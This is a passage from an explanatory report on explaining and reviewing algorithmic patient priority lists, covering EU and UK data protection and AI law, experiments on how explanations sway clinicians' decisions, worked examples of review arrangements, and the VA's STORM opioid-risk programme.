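It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amendments kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 except for provisions with their own dates (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), and Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk requirements. On that reading, patients already have the right. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make Annex III systems high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A hospital could reasonably argue that the right does not yet cover any system.

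The Act's treatment of medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to another part of the Act, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The July 2026 amendments left medical devices where they were but moved machinery to that part, so most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery.

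### Data protection law and two credit scores

A European patient who wants an explanation today has a better chance of getting one under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers simple rules as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, which generally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

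In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after her bank received her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The ruling weakened the argument a health service might make that its patient selection is not solely automated because a nurse reviews the list.

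The judgment suggests that having a nurse approve nearly every name would not take the nurse-call list outside Article 22. The man has an even stronger case, since no one considered whether to leave him off and his exclusion was therefore fully automated. It is still arguable whether missing a phone call is significant enough. European data protection authorities count decisions affecting access to health services as potentially significant, but it would be much easier to argue that losing a place on an operating list meets the threshold.

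In the second case, a customer in Austria was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement, because she could not be expected to follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

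That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed partly with the GDPR in mind. The judgment's word "actually" rules out an explanation that is merely plausible, but a health service could still tell the woman on the nurse-call list about her heart failure instead of her assumed BMI.

Dun & Bradstreet also cited trade secrets as a reason not to explain. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A health service that buys a secret model therefore cannot refuse patients an explanation simply because the vendor won't allow one.

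Article 15 also lets anyone ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, whether or not a decision was automated. The copy should include any score and any value the system has assumed. The woman could find the invented BMI this way and have it corrected, even if the nurse's review was thorough. However, she would have to know to ask, and the organisation normally has a month to reply, by which time next month's list would be out.

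### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically in many more situations, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and have a human step in. This change largely excludes health data, for which a solely automated decision still needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law.

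The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so explanations can affect whether a decision counts as solely automated. If the nurse can see the three items behind the 9 points and has time to check them, her involvement is probably meaningful. If she sees only a name and a button marked "confirm", the health service may, in law, have been making automated decisions about patients' health without the required basis. No human was involved in the decision about the man with 7 points. The two EU judgments do not bind British courts, since both came after the UK had left, but courts may take them into account.

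The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020 called *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. It distinguishes six things a person might want to know: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, which data went into it, whether it was fair, whether the system is safe and accurate, and what its effects are. The list helps anyone writing to a patient, because a chart of feature attributions would cover only one or two of the six. The guidance is not legally binding, and it predates the 2025 Act.

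The FDA and the UK and Canadian device regulators have jointly published transparency principles for software that counts as a medical device. The regulators ask developers to communicate a product's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". They therefore consider it desirable to explain the logic, but accept that some products will not have an explanation.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and public bodies that deal directly with the public, to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people. The record must include the tool's owner, its purpose, how staff use it, the data involved and the main risks. The government made this compulsory in 2024 through policy rather than legislation, so a patient cannot sue under the standard itself over a missing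 record. A national list of patients for nurses to call would need a record, but a list that a single hospital built for itself probably would not.

A record describes a tool in general, so a GP could not learn from QCovid's record which illness had put a patient on the shielding list. Publishing a record also does not ensure that the tool's rule is sound.

### Should explanations be compulsory?

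The first argument for compulsory explanations is that it is unfair to make clinicians responsible for a decision while withholding the information they need to make it. Health services ask reviewers to accept or override listings, and a nurse who wrongly removes a patient may have to answer for it. The FDA's fourth criterion reflects a similar idea, that clinicians should use their own judgement and so must be able to see what a recommendation is based on. The argument is weaker where clinicians have no real power to change the result, as when UK doctors could not move a patient up the liver list.

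A patient's claim to an explanation does not depend on whether the clinician is allowed to act on it. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, because people cannot challenge reasons they do not know. A transplant patient who thinks their score is wrong needs that explanation to contest it.

The best-known opposing case is *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), which argues that present methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions. Many of its examples are medical images, where software produces a heat map of the areas that influenced a diagnosis. The map may highlight part of a lung without showing what about it mattered, and doctors tend to assume that the model used the features they would have looked for. The paper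 prefers thorough testing on many different groups of patients, and considers explanation methods useful mainly to developers and auditors looking for faults in a model as a whole.

Medicine already accepts treatments that are known to work even when no one can explain how. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. If a model has been shown to find the patients who benefit from a nurse's call, requiring explanations as well might lead a service to choose a less accurate model. If Rudin is right, the loss of accuracy would matter mainly in tasks such as reading scans.

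A legal duty to explain can also produce bad explanations, because a developer who has to supply one may pick the most convincing instead of the most faithful. A reviewer who trusts a listing more because it came with reasons could make worse decisions than one who got only the patient's name. The experimental evidence on whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions is mixed.

These objections are strong against compulsory feature attributions but much weaker against a duty to show the data that the system used. A list of the woman's three items, with one marked as assumed, does not approximate the model and leaves little to interpret. Testing cannot replace this list, because a test measures how often the model is right and not whether anyone weighed her. A model may perform very well across 100,000 patients and still be wrong about her. English GPs could not see that QCovid had counted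 past gestational diabetes as type 2 diabetes, and they could not have learned this from the model's overall accuracy.

Testing whether an algorithm predicts accurately can miss that it predicts the wrong thing. A law requiring only validated predictions might well have allowed the algorithm that ranked patients by cost. A legal duty to test would have to require comparing the list with what it is meant to reflect, such as how ill the patients are.

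A reasonable law could therefore entitle the reviewer, and any patient who asks, to see the data used, the values assumed, the score and the cut-off. It could also require the organisation running the list to test the rule on whole groups of patients and publish the results. A more elaborate account of the model's reasoning could remain optional until the developer had shown that it was faithful. The FDA's guidance already recommends much of what the reviewer would need, but only for software whose developer wants to avoid device regulation. European data protection law lets patients obtain much of the same information, but they have to ask for it, and patients who don't know that a list exists are unlikely to do so.

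## Experiments on how explanations change clinicians' decisions

The FDA's fourth criterion rests on the assumption that clinicians will make better use of a recommendation if they can see the basis for it. Researchers have tested this by asking clinicians to choose a dose, a diagnosis or a place of care with and without an explanation. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments measured different things.

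### What a good test measures

Suppose a nurse reviews 100 listings, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The nurse sees only the names, or the names with one of two charts. Chart A gives polished reasons for every listing. Chart B shows the data behind each listing and marks any assumed values. These figures are invented:

| | Names only | Chart A | Chart B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct listings accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 | 76 |
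| Wrong listings accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| All listings accepted, out of 100 | 76 | 94 | 80 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 78 | 92 |
| Seconds per listing | 40 | 25 | 50 |

Compared with seeing names alone, the nurse who sees chart A agrees with the system far more often, works faster and would probably report trusting it more, but makes slightly worse decisions. A nurse who accepted all 100 names without checking them would get 80 right. With chart B, the nurse agrees with the system only slightly more often than with names alone, but makes 12 more correct decisions.

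A good test includes wrong advice and counts how often clinicians accept it, separately from how often they accept correct advice. It also needs a comparison in which clinicians see the recommendation without the explanation, to show whether the explanation itself changed their decisions. The number of right decisions doesn't show which kind of error clinicians made, and removing a patient who needs a service may do more harm than keeping one who doesn't.

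Many studies only collect ratings. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a system for detecting abnormal heart rhythms. Eleven of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP "increases trust" in the system's predictions. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, though Chart A might well have received the same ratings.

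Trust is also hard to compare across studies. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. Some defined it as a willingness to rely on a system and others as an attitude towards it, and a clinician can have one without the other.

### Explanations and accuracy

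In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 patients with type 2 diabetes. Four had one to three years of experience, and the other four had more. They all worked through the same cases three times, at least a week apart, first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The explanation used a relative of the Shapley value that also assigns contributions to pairs of items. Three specialists agreed on the reference doses.

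| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians did significantly better when the AI gave them a dose and an explanation than with no AI, and most of the improvement came from the less experienced ones. Their confidence rose again when the explanation was added to the dose, but the further gain in performance was small enough to be due to chance. The explanation always came last, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the same cases.

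For ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's dose but made the explanation meaningless by shuffling which contribution belonged to which item, without warning the clinicians. The benefit of the explanation shrank or even reversed, especially for less experienced clinicians. This is good evidence that the content of an explanation matters and that clinicians are not reassured by just any chart. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the loss may have come from clinicians becoming less confident, which is a reasonable response to a meaningless explanation.

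A different concern is that the genuine explanations may have hidden faults in the model. He and colleagues had specialists correct explanations that made no medical sense and built the corrections into the software. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, while the corrected one showed it as a reason to raise it. If the original explanation had misdescribed the model, the correction was an improvement. But if the model really did respond the wrong way, the original explanation was faithful to it, and the correction hid a fault that the clinician needed to see.

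*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AICare, a tool that charts a patient's risk over time, lists the measurements that contributed most and adds a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians in China, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics, each assessed five patients with AICare and five from the records alone. With the tool, their confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 and mental workload fell from 47 to 42 out of 100. Both changes were statistically significant.

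The change in accuracy was not significant. Zhu and colleagues could measure accuracy properly for only eight of the kidney clinicians, who were right 62.5% of the time without AICare and 72.5% with it, a difference of four judgements out of 40. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among the three junior ones, but with so few people, either change could be due to chance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, because nobody saw AICare's predictions without the explanations.

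Screen recordings of 12 of the clinicians suggest a possible reason for the difference. The senior clinicians inspected points on the risk chart about three and a half times as often as the junior ones. They averaged 132 seconds per case with the tool and 114 without it, while the junior clinicians averaged 75 seconds with it and 111 without it. The senior clinicians seem to have used the display to check the AI, while the junior ones seem to have used it to finish sooner. Only three of the recordings came from junior clinicians, so this explanation is tentative and needs further testing.

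### Accepting wrong advice

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian hospital doctors predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed admission or could go home. Each doctor saw ten cases. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some were.

Ten doctors judged ten cases each and agreed with 86% of the predictions. Only 50 of the 100 predictions were correct, so the doctors must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

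This result may be less alarming than it looks. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the doctors who thought aloud as they worked suggested that many of these cases were borderline. The doctors also saw all the correct predictions first, which may have built their trust before the errors began. Most importantly, they saw three explanations with every case, so although they clearly tended to agree with the predictions, the explanations may not have been the cause.

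The two doctors who had said they were sceptical of AI still agreed with 90% of the predictions. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience. One doctor spent longer on the patients' details when the prediction was wrong, but still accepted nearly all the predictions.

An older and much larger experiment does separate the effect of explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw predictions from ordinary models and from deliberately biased models, for example ones biased towards one diagnosis for older patients. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps on chest X-rays.

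| | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned clinicians. Yet clinicians who saw the heat maps did only about 2 percentage points better than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Biased advice hurt clinicians' performance far more than good advice improved it, and the explanations hardly changed that.

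### How far advice moves a decision

When the decision is a number, such as a dose or a probability, researchers often measure how far the advice moved the clinician:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

A weight of 0 means that the clinician ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the clinician adopted it completely. If a doctor first estimates a patient's chance of survival at 20%, the AI estimates 60%, and the doctor settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5.

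*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur and colleagues, 2025) used this measure with 63 surgeons and physicians who order blood before operations. The average weight was 0.50 for doctors who saw only the AI's result, 0.61 for those who also saw a SHAP chart and 0.73 for those who saw the chart with a written clinical explanation. Trust and satisfaction increased in the same order. This is fairly strong evidence that plain clinical language makes advice more persuasive. But the weight measures the advice's influence, not its accuracy, so a weight of 0.73 is good only if the advice is better than the doctor's first judgement.

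In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems on rapid triage decisions* (2023), Laxar and colleagues had 32 physicians estimate critically ill patients' chance of survival before and after seeing the estimate of one of two AI systems, only one of which gave explanations. The weight of advice, which measures how far the physicians moved toward the AI's estimate, did not differ significantly between the systems. Physicians left their estimate unchanged in about 30% of cases, and otherwise typically moved about halfway to the AI's. They still gave the system with explanations a median trust rating of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the other, so trust ratings alone would have been a misleading measure of how explanations affected their decisions.

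Nagendran and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with 86 intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The doctors prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs with no help, with information about what other doctors had done, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and an explanation. The AI recommendation changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not change them further. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanation was were unrelated to how much it had influenced their prescriptions.

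Information other than explanations also influences decisions. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive-care teams, then listened to 25 physicians think aloud about difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Different AI displays showed unusual facts about the patient, predicted risks, what other clinicians had done or a recommended plan. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine prescribed them. Of the six who saw no AI display, only one considered them.

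For another patient, a display flagged a history of heart valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked further into the record, decided that the problem had resolved and became more willing to give fluids, even though the flag seemed like a reason not to. The flag was useful because it prompted the physicians to check the record, an effect that a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss.

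Sivaraman and colleagues also noticed physicians making up their own reasons for surprising recommendations. One physician saw a prediction that a patient would do best if all treatment for low blood pressure stopped, and guessed that a sedative might be causing the low pressure. The guess may have been right, but a physician who fills in a missing explanation can come to trust a recommendation for a reason the model never used. Leaving out the explanation therefore does not prevent clinicians from trusting a recommendation too much.

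### What clinicians prefer

Clinicians tend to like feature attributions. Brown and colleagues compared them with rules and counterfactual explanations. A rule gives conditions that are enough to produce the result, regardless of the patient's other data. For example, one patient's result remained high risk as long as four measurements, including heart rate and breathing rate, stayed above certain values.

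Besides collecting opinions, Brown and colleagues asked participants to rank the five items of data that they thought mattered most for each patient, and let them change the ranking after each explanation. All three kinds of explanation changed the rankings, and therefore influenced what clinicians paid attention to. Attributions had the strongest effects overall. However, all five patients were meant to be at high risk, as the model predicted, so the study could not test whether any of the explanations would help a clinician reject a false alarm.

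Preferences also depend on the clinician's work. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, the infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and a small decision tree in 36%, and one said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors already have in mind. The two doctors who thought aloud averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on each tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of reading a tree may encourage critical thinking. If so, the most popular format may not be the safest, though their experiment could not test this.

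The format of an explanation can matter more than the method used to calculate it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that measures how the result changes when one item is missing. Medical students and members of the public found Occlusion-1 easier to understand and trusted it more. But after accounting for format, the researchers found a clear difference only between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart, so participants seem to have preferred the text rather than Occlusion-1 itself.

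Some clinicians see little need for an explanation. In Wysocki and colleagues' study of CORONET, the tool for patients with cancer and COVID-19, adding an explanation to the recommendation did not significantly change the 23 health professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Most already considered the recommendation alone useful and reliable, and those with less expertise found it more helpful. However, in a preprint of the same study, Lee and Freitas (2022) and their co-authors reported that the explanations had negative effects on a sizeable group of participants, who showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

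### Reasons that conflict or are no use

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same result, but clinicians do not always mind. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses about a tool that warns when a patient may deteriorate. The researchers showed them alerts for two patients, with the top three reasons from each of two methods. For one patient, only one method's list included the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. For the other, both lists included it but ranked it differently.

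Most of the clinicians were not worried by conflicting explanations, as long as the alert was right. They regarded an alert as a prompt to examine the patient, and several pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion. This is reasonable in intensive care, where someone can go to the bedside within minutes, but it could be weeks before anyone examines a patient on a list for operations or phone calls. Rahman and colleagues also used only correct alerts. A reviewer does not know in advance whether an alert is correct, and conflicting explanations might be the only sign that something is wrong.

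Clinicians were less tolerant of reasons they couldn't act on. One nurse told Rahman and colleagues that everyone knows patients who stay longer in hospital are at greater risk, so listing the length of stay as a reason added nothing. A doctor warned that information without context could "make me less certain". Many wanted to see trends in measurements such as breathing rate, which suggest what to check next.

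Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts because the bars and colours gave them a quick overview, but some needed the units explained, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Several wanted the chart to show normal ranges so they could see whether a measurement was abnormal as well as how much it had contributed. Many also liked that the reasons matched their own experience. This match is reassuring when the model is right, but it could also make clinicians more likely to believe a wrong result.

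Sometimes an explanation is better suited to someone other than the person who has to act on it. In interviews about a planned tool for detecting cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle, from scans of lung cancer patients, seven of 13 clinicians called an explanation essential. But when they saw a sample SHAP chart, only a few nuclear medicine specialists, who work with scans, said they could use the items on it, while the doctors who treat the patients could not.

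### Why the results differ

Much depends on how good the AI is. In the invented example, chart A raised acceptance of correct listings from 85% to 95%, and acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 90%. If a share p of the listings is correct, the change in the share of right decisions is:

0.10 × p − 0.50 × (1 − p)

This is zero when p is about 83%. Chart A causes two more mistakes per 100 if 80% of the listings are correct, but prevents seven if 95% are correct. The same persuasive chart can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, although the nurse spots errors no better in either. Bergomi and colleagues made half of the predictions wrong, a level at which almost any extra agreement is dangerous. The same kind of explanation may look excellent in an experiment with a very accurate model.

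The effect of clinicians' experience varied between studies. Less experienced clinicians benefited most from good explanations of insulin doses but were also harmed most by faulty ones, probably because they had less knowledge to check them against. Among the Italian doctors, those with more experience agreed with the AI more often. Laxar and colleagues found no difference in weight of advice between qualified specialists and trainees. The findings are mixed, so a health service should not assume that a senior reviewer will catch the system's mistakes.

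The type of task also affects what an experiment can detect. A doctor who is partly persuaded by a recommended dose can move partway towards it, but a doctor deciding on admission has to accept or reject the advice. The sepsis cases often had no single right answer, so a change of plan could not simply count as a success or a mistake.

For priority lists, it may matter most whether the reader can check the explanation. Clinicians can check the record when told that a patient has a certain illness, but they have to guess why an area highlighted on a heat map mattered. One of the kidney specialists who tried AICare noticed that the written summary mentioned a digestive disease that, according to the record, the patient didn't have. The specialist could reject the claim at once because the display also contained the data. The physicians who saw the flag about heart valve disease could also find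 out whether it still applied.

None of these experiments directly compared explanations that clinicians could check with ones they could not, so this is only a plausible interpretation. Even if it is correct, checking the data would not have helped with the biased models in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, where the patient's age was recorded correctly but the model gave it too much weight.

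### From single patients to lists

None of these experiments required clinicians to choose between patients for a limited number of places. Laxar and colleagues studied triage, but their physicians estimated survival for one patient at a time. Rahman and colleagues showed a tool that listed patients at risk, but their interviews concentrated on the reasons for individual alerts.

*Designing explainable AI to improve human-AI team performance* (Subramanian, Canfield and Shank, 2024) describes the study closest to a choice between patients, which used workshops and interviews about donor kidneys in the US. Transplant staff considered a donor kidney and a short list of possible recipients, and decided which of them they would accept it for. Staff from the organisations that place donated organs decided which transplant centres to approach and in what order. Both groups then saw an AI model's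 prediction, which was wrong in some scenarios.

In a later workshop, participants compared four displays. The first gave only a yes-or-no prediction. The second added a confidence rating, the third also listed the factors that had raised or lowered the prediction, and the fourth also showed how sensitive the prediction was to each factor. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that experts such as surgeons want little or no explanation in easy cases, but that nearly everyone wants the option of seeing one in hard cases. The sessions collected opinions and did not measure whether any display led to better choices. Subramanian and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, in which explanations improved trust but did not always improve the joint performance of the person and the AI.

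Some findings probably do carry over to lists. A nurse checking whether a patient belongs on a list does much the same thing as a doctor checking a recommended admission, and is likely to be just as tempted to agree. There is no obvious reason why a wrong but plausible explanation would be less persuasive on a list. What clinicians say about explanations has also differed from what they do with them in several tasks.

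Other findings apply less well to patient selection. In the experiments, clinicians saw the patient they were judging, but usually no one reviews a patient wrongly left off a list or sees an explanation for the omission. Clinicians also did not have to consider whether one patient's score was really better than another's, or whether the cut-off fell between two patients who were nearly tied. An explanation that helps a doctor judge one patient could distract from that comparison, because it doesn't cover the next patient on the list.

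Errors would also be far rarer on a well-run list than in the Italian experiment, with perhaps two listings in 100 wrong. A reviewer who has accepted 50 correct listings in a row is likely to be less alert than a clinician who sees ten cases in an experiment and knows that some contain errors.

People reviewing a list also have less time for each patient. The clinicians using AICare took about two minutes per patient, and at that pace a list of 50 would take more than an hour and a half. A busy nurse would probably read only a few of the explanations closely, and nobody has tested which ones. If the nurse opened explanations only for patients they were surprised to see on the list, an assumed BMI for any other patient would go unchecked.

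One senior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that they would trust the tool to provide "a list of people that I should see", but not to choose a drug or a dose. This makes sense on a ward, where a patient placed too low on the list still gets seen later that day, but when a list has limited places, that patient may not be seen at all.

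## How reviewers accept or override a listing in practice

A nurse's options with a priority list depend largely on how the service has set up the review, including what the screen shows and what happens to patients nobody has time to check. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs two large programmes in which clinicians review listed patients and can see their risk factors, and it has studied the results of both.

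### One review, step by step

The woman on the invented nurse-call list has 9 points, and the cut-off is 8. She gets 4 points for a recent admission, 3 for heart failure and 2 for an assumed BMI.

The nurse first looks at the result and its reasons. The screen should show the score, the cut-off, the date of the calculation and the three items, with the BMI marked as assumed. Without the cut-off, the nurse can't tell that losing 2 points would take the woman off the list. Without the date, the nurse may compare the score with a record that has since changed, and mistake a correct calculation for an error.

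The nurse then checks the items against the record. Each item should link to the entry behind it, so that clicking on "recent admission" opens the discharge letter. Otherwise the nurse will spend most of the review searching and may check only what is easiest to find. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking less work.

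Next the nurse adds facts that the system lacked. If a clinic measured the woman's BMI at 24 last week, the nurse should be able to enter it and see the score fall to 7. The nurse also needs a separate box for facts that the score doesn't use, such as the weekly visits the woman already gets from a heart failure nurse. Without that box, a nurse who thinks a patient deserves a call for another reason may be tempted to leave a wrong entry uncorrected because it keeps the patient on the list.

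The nurse needs the option to wait for more information, as well as to accept or remove a patient. Otherwise, a nurse who can't find a patient's BMI has to guess. The screen should also show how long the decision lasts. If the software rebuilds the list every month and ignores earlier decisions, a patient the nurse removes in May could be back in June.

Finally, the nurse records the reason for the decision. The software should save a copy of the screen with it. Six months later the record will show a BMI of 24, and without the copy an auditor could not work out why the woman had scored 9.

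### Three arrangements for 1,000 patients

A service can list patients by default and let a reviewer remove them, as NHS Digital did with the QCovid patients. It can list patients only after a reviewer approves them, as the US care-management programme did. The software can also propose one patient at a time and wait for a decision before showing the next.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 patients and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing everyone would take 50 hours, but the nurse has 20 hours before the calls begin, enough to review 400 patients in random order. Of every 100 flagged patients, 80 belong on the list, and the nurse accepts 75 of them and wrongly removes five. Of the 20 who don't belong, the nurse removes 15 and wrongly accepts five.

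| Hours of review | Arrangement | Rightly listed | Wrongly listed | Wrongly left off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Listed unless removed | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| 0 | Listed once approved | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 20 | Listed unless removed | 780 | 140 | 20 |
| 20 | Listed once approved | 300 | 20 | 500 |
| 50 | Either | 750 | 50 | 50 |

The two arrangements give the same result once the nurse has reviewed everyone. After 20 hours they differ only for the 600 patients still waiting for review, of whom 480 belong on the list and 120 do not. Listing all 600 is better than listing none unless a wrong listing does more than four times as much harm as a wrong omission. An unnecessary phone call does little harm, so the nurse-call list should probably include patients by default. An unnecessary operation can do much more harm, so the same default may not suit a surgical list.

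Review can also make a list worse. In the table, 50 hours of review removes 150 patients who don't belong on the list and 50 who do. If leaving out a patient who needs a call is more than three times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the service would do better to skip this review and call everyone on the list.

Proposing patients one at a time gives the same result after 20 hours as requiring approval, but it saves work when places are limited. With 160 places, the nurse can stop after about 200 reviews, or ten hours, having accepted 150 patients who belong and ten who don't. This method also prevents a tired nurse from approving a whole page with one click. However, the nurse can't compare patients side by side, and the order of the queue matters because patients near the end may never be reviewed.

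A service can also direct the nurse to the listings most likely to be wrong. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients have an assumed value, and those 300 include 120 of the 200 wrong listings. Reviewing them would take 15 hours and, if the nurse spots wrong listings at the same rate as before, catch 90 of the 120. Reviewing 300 patients at random would catch 45 wrong listings.

The largest lists are too long to review in full, however the work is arranged. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, had around 400,000 patients waiting for follow-up appointments in 2023, according to Shelford Group's *Data led prioritisation* (2023). Spending three minutes reviewing each patient would take 20,000 hours. The trust called manual prioritisation impractical and developed clinical rules to rank the patients by computer, starting with its diabetes service.

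When patients are listed by default, the nurse may also be blamed for wrong listings they had no time to open. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn that companies that simply add a clinician as a final checkpoint risk creating "liability sinks", people who absorb the blame for decisions made by others. In workshops that Bjelogrlic and colleagues held at Geneva University Hospitals, however, 84% of participants rated human review of automated decisions as critical, a higher share than for any other measure. The panel was small and its members had volunteered, but the result is a reason for services to publish how many listings a person actually reviewed.

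### Opioid risk: STORM

The VA's Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient taking prescribed opioids will have an overdose or a suicide-related event. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes its dashboard, which updates every night. For each patient, the dashboard shows the estimated risk as a percentage, a category from low to very high, and the diagnoses and prescriptions that count as risk factors. It also shows which precautions the patient's clinicians have taken and any upcoming appointments.

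The dashboard pairs these risk factors with suggested actions, such as supplying the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, according to *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), from the US health research agency AHRQ. A team that includes a mental health or addiction specialist reviews the case and records its conclusions in a standard note. The team mainly decides whether to change the patient's care, not whether the patient belongs on the list.

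In March 2018 the VA ordered its hospitals to review every patient in the top 1% of risk. It then widened the order to the top 5%, starting with a randomly chosen half of the hospitals and adding the rest about six months later. Staff were not told about the change, but the dashboard began to label more patients "very high" risk. Researchers could therefore compare patients between the top 1% and the top 5% who fell under the order with patients who had similar scores but did not.

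AHRQ reports that patients under the order had 22% lower odds of dying within 127 days (confidence interval 7% to 35%). Recorded overdoses, falls and other serious events did not clearly change. This is possibly because reviews brought patients into contact with VA staff, who then recorded more of these events, whereas deaths are recorded with or without that contact.

This is stronger evidence than most patient lists have, but the size of the effect is hard to explain. The raw death rate was 6.9% under the order and 6.7% without it, and the benefit appeared only after adjustment for hospital, month and patient characteristics. Some adjustment is necessary in this kind of trial because more patients come under the order as time passes. Staff reviewed only 29.8% of the patients under the order, compared with 4.2% of the others. If the extra reviews alone produced the 22% reduction, they must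 have prevented about four in five of the deaths expected among the patients who got them, assuming those patients were at average risk. If the true reduction were at the small end of the confidence interval, preventing about one in four would be enough. The true effect may therefore be smaller than 22%, or staff may have changed patients' care in response to the "very high" label without recording a review.

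The wider order may have harmed some patients. Among people newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial, the odds of death within 90 days were 74% higher under it. The increase was largest among those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it. This comparison is less reliable, because the reviews could have influenced who was diagnosed and whose prescription stopped. But the result is plausible, because a reviewer who sees opioids listed as a reason may stop them, and stopping them can be dangerous.

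The wider order also created a lot of work, and AHRQ reports that hospitals found the additional reviews challenging. In January 2022, the review requirement still covered the top 5%.

### Suicide risk: REACH VET

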